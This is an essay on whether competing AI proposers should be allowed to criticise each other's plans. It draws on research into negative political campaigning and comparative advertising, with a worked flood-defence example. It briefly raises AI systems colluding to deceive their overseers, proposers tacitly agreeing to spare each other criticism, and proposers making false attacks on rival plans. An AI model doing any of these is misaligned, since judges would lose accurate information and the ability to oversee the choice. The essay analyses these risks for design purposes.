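# Negative campaigning and comparative advertising as precedents for letting AI proposers criticise rival plans

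## What it means to disparage a rival, and who hears it

Political candidates criticise their opponents, and firms run advertisements against competitors they name. Researchers have studied both practices for decades, and legislators and courts have set rules for them. People who design systems in which AI models compete must now decide whether to let the models criticise each other's plans, and what criticism to forbid. Suppose a town has money for one flood-defence scheme and asks three AI systems for a plan. System A proposes a pumping station, system B a higher river wall, and system C a wetland where the water can spread. Before the town's engineer picks one, each system may add a page of comments on the other two plans. System A might use its page to point out that B's wall would push the flood onto the village downstream. It might also claim, without evidence, that C's wetland will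 fill the town with mosquitoes.

The set-up follows an idea that Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, calls the open agency. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), argues against giving a large task to a single AI that both plans and acts. Some models would instead write many different plans, critics would help select among them, and other systems would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. These are roles, and one capable model could fill several of them. (The researcher known as davidad used a similar name for a separate proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, and later replaced it with "Safeguarded AI".)

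An AI system that submits a plan in competition with others is a *proposer*, and the person or AI model that chooses is the *judge*. Who criticises the plans is less settled. In Drexler's 2023 text, the critics are a separate group. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler has the plan-writing models "compete to develop brilliant proposals and critiques", and other AI systems then advise the humans who choose. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's more recent restatement, keeps that arrangement. A proposer gains when a rival's plan is rejected, whether or not the plan deserved it, while a reviewer with no plan in the contest has no such interest. Some builders have chosen separate reviewers. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), for example, describes an "AI office" in which critics run on different models from the writers whose work they check.

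Drexler argues for rivalry between AI systems because he worries that they might collude to deceive the people they serve. Collusion gets harder as the systems become more numerous and more different, and as their goals come into conflict. It is most fragile when a single defector can expose it, and a proposer that gains by exposing a rival's hidden flaw is a good candidate for that defector. But Drexler also lists free communication and repeated, observable decisions among the conditions that make collusion easier. Proposers that comment on each other's plans in contest after contest could have both, and two of them could settle into sparing each other criticism. Neither of Drexler's later texts sets rules for what one proposer may write about another, so political campaigns and advertising are useful precedents.

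### The vocabulary of attack

*Negative campaigning* means campaign messages that criticise an opponent rather than promote the sponsor, such as a leaflet telling voters that the mayor missed half the council's meetings. If the leaflet adds that the challenger has never missed one, it becomes a *contrast advertisement*, which both criticises a rival and promotes the sponsor. *GOP Candidates More Negative than Democrats* (2018), by the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising on American television, sorts advertisements by which candidates appear in them. If an advertisement praises a candidate for opposing President Trump and leaves out the candidate's own opponent, the project counts it as positive, even if its tone is angry.

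By this definition, attacks are common. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) counted about 2.6 million ad airings in the last nine weeks of the 2024 federal campaigns, of which 48 percent were negative, 30 percent contrast and 22 percent positive. Purely negative ads made up 29 percent of those that candidates ran alone, 71 percent of those from issue groups and 97 percent of those that parties ran alone. One plausible reason for the difference is *backlash*, the loss of regard or support that an attacker suffers for attacking, since a group with no name on the ballot has less to lose. A proposer that signs its comments is in the same position as a candidate, while a critic that secretly worked for a proposer would be in the same position as an issue group.

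None of this counting depends on whether the criticism is true or fair. The political scientist John Geer, whose book on attack advertisements Vanderbilt University (2006) announced, defines negativity as any criticism one candidate levels at another during a campaign. According to *Rethinking the Concept of Negativity*, scholars now mostly follow the directional definition, which depends only on whom a message is about, while many members of the public mean only criticism they find unfair. A ban on negative comments in the scholars' sense would stop system A from mentioning the flooded village, whereas a ban in the public's sense would allow it but would depend on who decides what is unfair.

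*Comparative advertising* compares the sponsor's product with a named or recognisable competitor. One example is a phone company's poster claiming that its network reaches more towns than a rival's, even if the poster identifies the rival only by its familiar colours. The comparison may be mild, and it may concern only price. *Disparagement* is a statement that lowers a rival's standing, whether in an advertisement, a campaign or a private conversation. A plumber disparages another plumber by telling a customer that the other's last boiler leaked. The statement may be false, true, or true but misleading. Rules that cover only false statements would not apply if the boiler did leak, but only because the householder had drilled through a pipe.

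The *attacker* is the one who criticises, the *target* is the one criticised, and any other option in the contest is a *bystander*. If the first of three bakeries on a street puts up a sign saying that the second sells yesterday's bread, customers who leave the second may go to the third instead of the first. A bystander's gain or loss from an attack is a *spillover*. Nobody can study spillover in a contest with only two options, because there is no bystander, but the town engineer has three plans and a real system might have thirty.

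Studies of these effects often report an *effect size*, written d, which is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average):

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If shoppers who saw an attack on a brand of soup rate it 5.6 out of 10 on average, shoppers who saw no attack rate it 6.0, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2, then the effect size d is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random shopper who saw no attack will rate the soup higher than a random shopper who did about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the attack had no effect. An effect this small can't be seen in any one person, but it can still decide a close election.

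### Choosing better and trusting less

An attack can change a judge's mind in two separate ways, and most of the disagreement about whether attacks do harm comes from confusing them. *Discrimination* is how well the judge tells good options from bad ones. One way to measure it is to count how often, across all pairs of options, the judge rates the better one higher. *General trust* is how favourably the judge regards the options as a whole, which can be measured by their average rating.

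Suppose the town's engineer rates each plan out of ten before and after reading the comments. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns give two possibilities for what the plans are really worth, which the engineer cannot see.

| Plan | Rating before comments | Rating after comments | True worth, if the plans are poor | True worth, if the plans are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pumps) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
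| B (wall) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| C (wetland) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Before the comments, the engineer could not tell the better plans from the worse ones. Afterwards the engineer puts all three pairs in the right order, so discrimination has gone from nothing to perfect. General trust has meanwhile dropped from 7 to 3. That drop is also an improvement if the plans are poor, because the engineer had greatly overrated them, but if the plans are good, the engineer now undervalues every one despite ranking them correctly.

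That last mistake does harm only if the engineer can refuse all three plans. Suppose that's allowed, and that leaving the river as it is would be worth 6 on the same scale. If the plans are poor, an engineer who drew lots would get a plan worth 3 on average, while one who has read the comments rejects all three and keeps the 6. If the plans are good, drawing lots would bring 7 on average, but the engineer who has read the comments again rejects all three and gets 6, passing over a plan worth 9. Now suppose the town must build one of the three. The engineer who has read the comments picks A in either case, getting 5 instead of 3 with poor plans and 9 instead of 7 with good ones, so the lost trust doesn't harm the choice.

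An election resembles a forced choice because someone wins the seat even if voters think little of all the candidates, although disgusted voters can stay at home. A shopper can leave without buying anything, and a judge of plans can usually reject every plan and ask for new ones. A general loss of trust in the proposers therefore affects the judge's decision, for better or worse.

The attacks in the table were accurate. If system C had persuaded the engineer of something false about plan A, the ratings might have gone to 2 for A and stayed at 7 for the others. Average trust would then fall only to 5.3, a much smaller drop than before, but the engineer would rank the best plan last. The size of the fall in trust is therefore very weak evidence of whether the attack helped. A study that finds people more cynical after seeing attack advertisements has found harm only if the candidates deserved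 more trust, and nobody knows the true worth of politicians as we know that of the plans in the table.

### How a judge of plans differs from a voter or a shopper

Most of the evidence on attacks comes from voters and shoppers, and only some of it should carry over to judges of plans. A result that depends on party loyalty is a poor guide to how an engineer reads a flood plan. Results are much more likely to carry over if they depend only on the contest having three options.

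The most obvious difference between voters and a judge of plans is attention. Voters mostly see attacks while trying to watch something else, whereas the judge has sat down to read the plans. Many voters know little about the lesser offices on the ballot, and the Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* describes voters in such races as often searching for informational shortcuts, so that a familiar name is already a significant advantage. The judge's advantage in attention shrinks as the number of proposers grows. If every proposer comments on every other, three proposers produce six comments and ten produce ninety, and a human judge facing ninety comments may start looking for shortcuts as well. In 2018, the share of attacks was unremarkable but the number of advertisements had risen steeply, and Erika Franklin Fowler, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, made the related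 point that the same proportion of attacks can feel more negative when there are more of them to see.

The stakes of a single decision also differ. One vote almost never settles an election, so a voter has little reason to spend an evening checking a claim about a senator's record. A shopper who believes a false claim about toothpaste loses the price of a tube and can switch next month. The engineer's choice decides what the town builds and lives with for decades. The engineer therefore has a strong reason to check the comments, but a false attack that succeeds also does far more harm.

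Voters bring prior loyalties, and these may change how an attack affects them. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) pooled the results of earlier studies. A passage from their work, quoted in Washington Monthly, reports some support for the idea that negative campaigns bring partisans out to vote and put independents off voting. This is only suggestive, because just nine studies addressed the question, too few for a statistically significant result. Shoppers have weaker loyalties, to the brand they bought last time. An engineer may also have a favourite supplier, but the town can hide which system wrote which plan, whereas an election can't hide the candidates' names from voters.

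The remaining factor, whether the audience can check a claim, probably matters most. A shopper can taste two soups but cannot easily test which of two painkillers works faster. A voter can look up a roll-call vote and still not know why the senator cast it. Plans vary even more in how easily they can be checked. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes EvoTrias, an AI system for improving computer programs, in which a coding agent proposes candidates and an isolated evaluator tests and scores each one. The highest score wins, so choosing a program doesn't require anyone's opinion of its rivals. Other plans are too large for any person to inspect. A reader commenting on Drexler's 2023 post gave the example of AI-designed nanosurgery, with terabytes of machine instructions, and argued that humans could not check any of it and would "need to have other AIs do it".

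Criticism from rivals is most useful toward that far end, where the judge would otherwise miss the flaw, but false criticism is also hardest to catch there. How far a claim from an interested party should move a judge is partly a matter of probability. Experiments on AI debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, test whether judges give such claims the right weight in practice. The town's engineer is somewhere in the middle. The engineer can use a computer model of the river to settle whether B's wall would flood the village downstream, but no model will settle whether the town will still be paying to maintain A's pumps in thirty years.

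## The argument that attacks inform

The case for allowing attacks is that anyone competing to be chosen tends to leave out their own weaknesses, while a rival usually has reason to reveal them. System B gains nothing by telling the town's engineer that its wall would flood the village downstream, but System A does, because the engineer may then choose the pumping station instead.

### Geer's study of presidential advertisements

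Geer's *In Defense of Negativity* (2006) makes this case for elections. Geer analysed all the television advertisements that American presidential candidates aired from 1960 to 2004. He counted the separate appeals within each one, so a contrast advertisement could add to both the negative and the positive totals.

Geer summarised the findings for newspaper readers in *Those negative ads are a positive thing* (2008), which Vanderbilt University republished. Negative ads were more likely than positive ones to discuss issues, to contain facts, and to deal with the important issues of the day. When they discussed issues, they were also more specific. Geer (2010), in *Fanning the Flames*, added that negative appeals had grown from about 20 percent of the content of presidential ads in the 1970s to over 60 percent in 2008. Personal attacks had stayed flat for forty years, and disagreements over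 policy accounted for most of the growth.

Geer's explanation is that attacks need evidence to work. Few people object when a candidate promises to grow the economy without explaining how, but to convince voters that an opponent would wreck it, the candidate has to point to a policy and explain what it would do. An attack without evidence tends to hurt the attacker. Geer's example is John McCain, who drew a good deal of criticism for a 2008 campaign ad claiming that Barack Obama supported sex education for six-year-olds. Attacks also supply information that candidates leave out about themselves. In 1988, Michael Dukakis's ads gave the impression that he supported defence more strongly than George H. W. Bush did, but Bush's campaign listed the defence programmes that Dukakis had opposed.

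An appeal can contain evidence and still mislead, which weakens the argument. Suppose a senator votes against a defence budget because it pays for an aircraft that doesn't fly. An attack ad can give the date of the vote and call the senator soft on defence, and a coder would correctly record an issue appeal supported by a fact. *In politics negativity can be positive* (Geer and Goldstein, 2008) concedes that many negative ads "unfairly, even scurrilously, isolate candidates' votes or statements", though it still treats negativity as an asset to democracy. Comparing negative ads with positive ones also sets a low standard, since candidates' praise of themselves often contains almost no information. A reviewer of *In Defense of Negativity* (2006) in the journal *Perspectives on Politics* accepted that only the opposition will bring up a candidate's weaknesses, but left open whether negative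 ads do this well or distort voters' choices. Counting appeals can't settle this, but other researchers have measured what voters learn.

Geer's later work also weakens the claim that attackers need evidence. In 2004 a group called Swift Boat Veterans for Truth ran an ad attacking John Kerry's service in Vietnam. The ad falls outside the set Geer describes because it didn't come from a candidate. About a million people saw it on television, according to Geer, but by September 80 percent of Americans had heard something about the attacks because journalists covered them so heavily. Geer concludes that news coverage now gives campaigns an extra reason to attack. An attacker who wants coverage needs controversy, and evidence is only one way to create it. A proposer writing comments for a single engineer isn't seeking news coverage, so Geer's original reasoning may apply better to the proposer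 than to a modern presidential campaign, provided the engineer marks down unsupported comments.

### How opposed interests can bring out the truth

Economists can prove a more general argument under stated assumptions. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a decision maker who depends on interested parties for information. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) restates their result as showing that the decision maker can always make the right choice if the parties are well informed and lying would always leave them worse off. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) gives a short proof for two parties who want opposite things.

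Consider only systems A and B, and let θ be how much more the pumping station is worth to the town than the wall, in millions of pounds. If θ is negative, the wall is better. Both systems have the value of θ, but the engineer does not. Each system aims to get its own plan chosen. There is no limit on how vague its claims can be, but they must all be true and the engineer must be able to check them. For example, system A could prove the exact value of θ, or only that it is between −4 and 10.

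Suppose θ is 2 and the engineer is about to choose the wall by mistake. System A can then prove the exact figure, and it will, because it gains when the engineer switches to the pumps. If θ is −2 and the engineer is about to choose the pumps, B can correct the mistake the same way. This works for every value of θ except zero, where the two plans are equally good, so the engineer always chooses correctly. The engineer doesn't need to understand the two systems' goals.

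The argument fails if B is not allowed to comment. System A proves only that θ is between −4 and 10. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 3, so a reasonable engineer chooses the pumps even when θ is −2. The engineer can't infer from A's vagueness that θ is low, because A would have had no need to say more if θ had been 5.

### Choosing between praise and attack

In that proof it doesn't matter whether a fact praises one plan or criticises the other. In the working paper *A rational choice model of informative positive and negative campaigning* (2004), later published as *Informative Positive and Negative Campaigning* (2006), the economists Mattias Polborn and David Yi argue that criticism might be necessary because candidates can prove some of their own good qualities but cannot prove that they have nothing to hide. When General Wesley Clark ran for the 2004 Democratic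 presidential nomination, his website quoted people from the military who admired him, but any four-star general has had admirers. Voters needed to know who thought badly of him and why, and his competitors were the ones with a reason to find out. In the same way, system B can list a hundred tests that its wall passes, but it can't show that there is no test the wall would fail.

Polborn and Yi assume that everything candidates tell voters is true and verifiable, and first suppose that candidates have room to reveal everything. For example, a candidate's integrity might be anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely, and only the rival can reveal it. If rivals attack only when it is below 5, voters who hear no attack conclude that it is between 5 and 10, and guess 7.5. But a rival who knows it is 6 can then do damage by revealing it, so rivals will attack whenever it is below 7.5.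 Voters who hear no attack will then guess 8.75, which gives rivals a reason to reveal an 8. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until rivals reveal everything.

But voters won't listen to everything, so Polborn and Yi next give each candidate one message, about either the candidate's own record or the rival's integrity. If both qualities run from 0 to 10, a candidate attacks when the rival's integrity falls short of 10 by more than the candidate's own record. For example, a candidate with a record of 6 attacks a rival with an integrity of 3, because the rival's shortfall of 7 is greater than 6. Voters learn that the rival's integrity is 3. They also infer that the attacker's record is below 7, because a candidate with a better record would have advertised it, and they lower their estimate of that record from 5 to 3.5.

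The attacker loses standing even though the attack was true, which is how Polborn and Yi explain backlash. Praising their own record would have been worse for this candidate, because voters would have learned that the record was 6 but would also have guessed 7 for the rival's integrity. The target can also gain from an attack. A candidate with a record of 2 would attack a rival whose integrity is 6, and voters would raise their estimate of the rival's integrity from 5 to 6.

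Polborn and Yi then calculate what voters would lose if a rule allowed only praise. They let the quality that candidates can reveal about themselves range from 0 to 1, and vary the range of the quality that only rivals can reveal. The table shows the winner's average total quality. The random-choice column, added here for comparison, shows the average candidate's total quality.

| Range of the quality only rivals can reveal | Random choice | Praise only | Praise or attack | Voters know everything |
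|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.917 | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| 0 to 1 | 1.000 | 1.166 | 1.200 | 1.233 |
| 0 to 2 | 1.500 | 1.666 | 1.842 | 1.871 |
| 0 to 5 | 3.000 | 3.166 | 3.835 | 3.849 |

In the last row, voters who hear only praise get about a fifth of the improvement over random choice that full knowledge would bring, while voters who also hear attacks get 98 percent of it. In the first row, a ban on attacks does almost no harm. So a ban on criticism does the most harm when the sponsor can't or won't reveal the important flaws. Voters in the model are disappointed when they see an attack, because it's usually bad news about both candidates, but they would choose worse if nobody could attack.

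Candidates don't pick the most useful subjects on their own. Polborn and Yi found a different way to divide praise and attack between the same situations that raises the winner's quality from 1.200 to 1.219 in the second row without changing how often candidates attack. A town might therefore do better to tell proposers which questions to answer about each other's plans than to try to reduce the number of attacks.

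### What happens when the assumptions fail

These results depend on three conditions: the judge can check the claims, the rivals know the flaws, and somebody has an interest in revealing each flaw.

When nobody can check a claim and the speaker faces no penalty for lying, the claim is informative only if the speaker would sometimes say the opposite. Sanesi and Vaccari describe two advisers with opposite but limited biases. When both recommend the same option, the decision maker can trust them, but when they disagree, the decision maker learns only that the case is not extreme. Stronger biases make disagreement more common. Proposers that always try to win would disagree every time, so the engineer would learn nothing from their recommendations.

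Most real claims are somewhere in between, because lying is possible but may harm the liar. In Vaccari's model, where bigger lies do the liar more harm, both sides sometimes tell the truth and sometimes lie. They are always truthful when one option is far better than the other, since a lie big enough to change the decision would harm the liar more than winning would help. Mistakes happen in closer cases. Sanesi and Vaccari compared one biased source with two opposed ones, using the same rule to pick the most plausible outcome in each case. The second source helps the decision maker if lying would do that source enough harm, because it then still restrains the first source while adding few distortions of its own. Legal penalties can deter lying, and a town could also bar a proposer who lies from later contests.

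People may not adjust well to this kind of competition. *Trust me* (2022) reports an experiment in which sellers with low-quality products, even those who suffered a lot from lying, lied more when they competed with each other. Buyers' beliefs and purchases were nearly the same with and without competition, so buyers failed to allow for the extra lies.

If rivals don't know a plan's flaws, their silence is only weak evidence that the plan is sound. An engineer who has learned to treat silence as a good sign will feel reassured about B's wall even if no other system modelled the river. Finding and documenting a flaw also takes effort. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence takes effort or money, a decision maker can be worse off with more sources, because each reveals less when it expects others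 to reveal more.

The third condition fails most easily in contests with several plans. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) covers contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each side chooses what information to release. If the number of options is limited, the decision maker almost always learns enough to choose the best one. But the contest isn't zero-sum if the engineer can reject every plan, because then all the plans can lose together. Suppose all three systems relied on the same outdated rainfall forecast. Pointing this out would get the critic's own plan rejected along with the others, so none of the systems would have a reason to do it, and the town would need a reviewer with no plan in the contest.

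Even when only one plan has a flaw, exposing it helps the other rivals as well as the critic, so the critic's reward shrinks as the number of proposers grows. Polborn and Yi expect races with three or more candidates to have fewer attacks than would be best for voters. As a rough calculation, suppose all plans start with an equal chance of winning, and exposing a flaw eliminates that plan and splits its chance equally among the rest. The critic then gains 50 percentage points with two proposers, about 17 with three, and about a tenth of a point with thirty.

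A proposer may also attack a rival plan to keep attention off its own. *Campaign Rhetoric and the Hide-&-Seek Game* (Bhattacharya, 2016) models campaigns in which the candidates' choices determine whom voters discuss. If the first candidate campaigns on their own merits and the second attacks them, voters learn only about the first, and the attacker avoids scrutiny. This is easier to prevent among proposers than among politicians, because the town can make the engineer examine every plan.

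### Telling different judges different truths

The arguments above also assume that everyone who decides sees the same information. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, models what can happen when they don't. A challenger runs against a status quo at 0 on a scale from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. Left-wing voters' ideal policy is at −0.2 and right-wing voters' is at 0.4, and the challenger needs the support of both groups to win. The challenger's true position is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The challenger may be vague about it but may not lie.

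With public advertising the challenger can't win, because any information that attracts one group puts off the other. With private messages, the challenger can tell left-wing voters that its position is between −0.4 and 0.2, and tell right-wing voters that it's between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range leans towards its audience just enough to make the challenger seem as good as the status quo. Both messages are true whenever the position is between −0.4 and 0.2, which is 30 percent of the scale, so the challenger's chance of winning rises from 0 to 30 percent. In nearly all of those wins, one of the groups would have rejected the challenger if it had known the true position.

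Titova's remedy is to publish every advertisement. The result depends on only one candidate sending private messages, and Titova notes that in earlier models where both did so, the truth came out. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) also finds that audiences can benefit from information selected for them, depending partly on the level of competition and how wary the audiences are. Private targeting is a risk for a committee but not for a single engineer. A proposer could privately send the finance officer true facts about the cost of B's wall and the ecologist true facts about its effect on fish, while leaving out whatever would reassure each of them. Showing every comment to the whole committee, and to the proposer it criticises, would take very little effort.

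### How much an allegation should count

The engineer will be unable to check some allegations before the decision. How much the engineer should believe them depends on how often rivals make such allegations about flawed plans compared with sound ones.

Suppose a plan has a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw, and rivals allege a flaw in 80 percent of flawed plans and 20 percent of sound ones. Out of 100 plans, 30 are flawed, and rivals attack 24 of those. They also attack 14 of the 70 sound plans. An attacked plan is therefore flawed in 24 cases out of 38:

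chance of a flaw after an allegation = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

Silence is informative too. Of the 62 plans that nobody attacks, only 6 are flawed, or about 10 percent.

Now suppose rivals allege a flaw 80 percent of the time whether or not there is one. They attack 24 flawed plans and 56 sound ones, so 24 of the 80 attacked plans are flawed. That is the same 30 percent as before, so an allegation should not change the estimate of whether a plan is flawed. How informative an allegation is depends on how much more likely a flawed plan is to attract one than a sound plan. It is four times as likely in the first situation and equally likely in the second.

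An engineer who mistakes the second situation for the first will put the risk at 63 percent for all 80 attacked plans. If the engineer refuses any plan with more than an even chance of a flaw, the town loses 56 sound plans. The 20 that remain are no safer than the original 100, because 6 of them, or 30 percent, are flawed. The engineer trusts plans much less in general but is no better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. An engineer who has become cynical about rivals' comments may make the opposite mistake, ignoring informative comments and accepting plans with a 63 percent chance of a flaw as if the chance were 30 percent.

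Agreement between rivals needs care for the same reason. In the first situation, if A and C examined B's wall independently and both alleged a flaw, the chance of a flaw would rise to about 87 percent. But A and C both gain if B loses, and if C repeats whatever A alleges, the chance stays at 63 percent. Sanesi and Vaccari show that with three or more sources, truthful reporting can be stable if the decision maker disregards a lone dissenter, but they don't claim that it survives when several sources coordinate their lies. The town could estimate the two rates by investigating a random sample of attacked and unattacked plans after each contest, including some that it didn't build.

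## What negative campaigns do to knowledge and votes

Voters in Polborn and Yi's model draw the right conclusion from every attack, but real voters may not, so researchers have had to measure whether they learn anything. The largest review of these measurements, by Lau and colleagues in 2007, covers 294 findings from 111 studies. It updated *The Effects of Negative Political Advertisements* (1999), by Lau, Sigelman and colleagues, which had concluded that attack ads work no better than positive ones. Consultants and journalists mostly continued to believe that attack ads work better. The number of studies had more than doubled by 2007, so the first review might have been wrong.

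### Finding and combining the studies

A meta-analysis draws its data from earlier studies, so it can go wrong if those studies aren't a fair sample. Researchers who find no effect often never publish, so Lau and colleagues looked for unpublished work too. In 2005 they asked about 275 scholars with even a remote interest in the subject for papers and for leads to other researchers. This brought in dozens of new studies, and they then added another year's conference papers. At least two of the three authors checked each study before including it.

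Studies qualified only if they compared negative ads or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. An effect of zero on votes therefore means that attacking did no better than the alternative, which was often self-praise, and the ads may still have had an effect.

The authors put every result on the d scale. This is simple for an experiment with two groups, but many of the studies were statistical analyses of surveys or election returns, in which tone was one of several factors. Such analyses usually report a t statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved the estimate). The authors converted it with the formula

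d = 2t / √df

where df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of cases minus the number of factors. A t of 2 is about the minimum for statistical significance. It becomes a d of 0.1 with 1,600 degrees of freedom, but 0.4 with only 100.

A plain average of these results would give a study of 24 people as much influence as a study of thousands. Weighting each finding by its number of participants corrects for this, and it shrank some effects a great deal. The estimated damage to the target's standing fell from 0.29 to 0.11, because many of the largest effects came from small studies. For example, an experiment on 451 people waiting for jury service found that attacks lowered regard for the target by 1.40, while a field experiment that reached thousands of young voters in Minnesota found a drop of 0.02.

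The other correction is for measurement error. People who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers. This randomness widens the spread of scores within each group, which makes d too small, because d is a difference divided by that spread. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't random, and the standard correction divides d by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, an effect of 0.11 becomes 0.11 / 0.8, or about 0.14. Most of the studies didn't report a reliability, so the correction uses typical values for them. The fully corrected figures are therefore partly guesswork, and this correction can only make an effect look larger.

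### What voters remembered, learned and felt

The table gives the fully corrected effects. In the first three rows, a positive number means more memory, interest or knowledge, and in the others it means an advantage for the attacker. The true average probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Outcome | Findings | Effect (d) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the ad | 21 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
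| Interest in the campaign | 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Regard for the target | 31 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Regard for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| Net regard (attacker compared with target) | 10 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Intended vote | 27 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Actual vote | 16 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

People remember negative ads better than positive ones. The effect is 0.35, which means that a random person who saw a negative ad will remember it better than a random person who saw a positive one about 60 times in 100. But results varied widely between studies, and in one small experiment people remembered the positive ads better. Negative campaigns didn't make people more interested in the election.

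People also learn slightly more from negative campaigns. Eleven of the fifteen findings pointed that way, but an effect of 0.07 means that only about 52 times in 100 would someone who saw a negative campaign know more than someone who didn't. Some of that difference may not come from learning. In a survey about Florida's 1998 election for governor, people who thought Jeb Bush's campaign was negative knew more about the candidates' positions, but people who follow politics closely are probably better at both noticing attacks and answering questions. Geer showed that attack ads contain more facts than positive ones, but audiences seem to remember few of them.

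Attacks lower regard for the target by 0.14 and for the attacker by 0.21. The second effect, the backlash that candidates fear, appeared in 33 of 40 findings. Subtracting one average from the other can't show whether attackers lose overall, because the two averages come from partly different sets of studies. Only ten findings compared the two candidates directly. Their average is −0.13, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.66, a severe net loss for the attacker, to 0.40, a solid gain. Lau and colleagues write in their discussion that attacks usually hurt the attacker more, which is a stronger claim than these ten findings can support.

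Only 12 of the 43 findings on votes favoured the attacker, and both averages are close to zero, though neither is precise. In an even two-way race, one person's vote has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations equals one point. On that conversion, the margin of error for intended votes is about eight points either way. The review is good evidence that attacks don't reliably win elections by a wide margin, but it doesn't rule out an advantage of two or three points.

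The authors also looked for conditions under which attacks work. It made no consistent difference whether the ads were purely negative or contrast ads, whether people saw one or several, or whether the attacker was a challenger or an incumbent. (The same review found no reliable fall in turnout, but slightly lower trust in government.)

### Whether voters chose better

None of these outcomes, including how well voters remember an attack, shows whether they picked the better candidate. A week after reading the comments on the flood plans, the town's engineer may remember the mosquitoes that system A warned about and forget the village downstream, although only the village was a real problem. The mosquito comment would still count as a success on a memory test.

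Knowledge is a better measure, but it is not sufficient. A voter who learns that a senator voted against a defence budget, but not why, may make a worse choice even though they will score higher on a quiz.

Vote totals don't help either. Suppose one candidate attacks another in each of two races, and the attacker is the better candidate in one race and the worse candidate in the other. The invented numbers below are the attacker's gain or loss in percentage points.

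| How voters respond | Attacker is the better candidate | Attacker is the worse candidate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks help them choose | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Attacks mislead them | −4 | +4 | 0 |

Either kind of voter would produce the average effect of zero that the meta-analysis found. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know which candidate was better, and elections don't reveal that. Experiments on judges of plans can use plans whose quality the researcher already knows.

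### Newer tests of attack and praise

Political scientists still rely on the 2007 review. *Why We Need to Pay Attention (Again) to Negative Campaigning*, published in *Political Communication*, calls it authoritative, and the Polarization Research Lab reports that later research has generally confirmed its main results. But the more recent studies are much larger, and their findings about tone differ.

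Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, repeated an experiment each week for 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed newly released ads from campaigns or outside groups to randomly chosen Americans, while a comparison group watched a car insurance ad. Everyone then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they would vote. Across 59 experiments, 34,000 people took part and 49 ads were tested. On average, an ad moved the rating of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points in the direction its makers wanted. It moved intended votes by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

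Coppock and colleagues conclude that attack ads did about as well as promotional ones, but their experiment could have missed a difference that campaigns would care about. They estimate that attack ads moved votes by 2.8 points more than promotional ads did, a difference four times the average effect of an ad. The margin of error was about 3.1 points, so the true difference could also be zero.

The weekly results also show how misleading a few small studies can be. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one large success and three ads that backfired. Theorists would then have looked for what made the successful ad special, although chance could explain most of the variation.

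In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from a company called Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 video ads on over 500,000 respondents. Swayable shared every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, so selective publication can't explain the results. The average ad moved votes by 2.3 points in 2018, and in 2020 by 1.2 points for lesser offices and 0.8 for the presidency. It was common for an ad to be 50 percent more or less effective than average.

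An ad's tone was a poor guide to its success. Research assistants recorded whether each ad was positive, negative or a contrast, and many other features, such as whether it cited facts or made viewers angry. Hardly any feature predicted success consistently from one set of elections to the next. But the campaigns chose the tone themselves, so the negative ads may have come from races where there was more to attack.

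Experiments like these measure opinions minutes after people see an ad. Studies of actual advertising and votes are closer to what campaigns want to know, and two recent ones found that tone mattered. In *Disentangling the Effects of Ad Tone on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice*, Gordon, Lovett and colleagues (2023) studied the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. Negative ads did more to change the candidates' vote shares, while positive ads brought more people to the polls. Their simulations suggest that tone alone could change the result of a close election.

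Bird and Peress (2025), in *Online Appendix to Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising*, estimate how more advertising by one candidate would have affected the 2000 Democratic primary between Al Gore and Bill Bradley. If the average viewer had seen about ten more of that candidate's ads, either candidate would have gained about 1.5 percentage points from positive ads and between 2.5 and 2.6 from negative ads. Primary voters can't rely on party labels, so advertising of any kind may influence them more.

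*Negative Advertising and the Dynamics of Candidate Support* (2016), by contrast, reports that candidates slowly lost support as their advertising became more negative than their opponent's. It compares ads with opinion polls over the last twelve weeks of 80 races for governor or senator.

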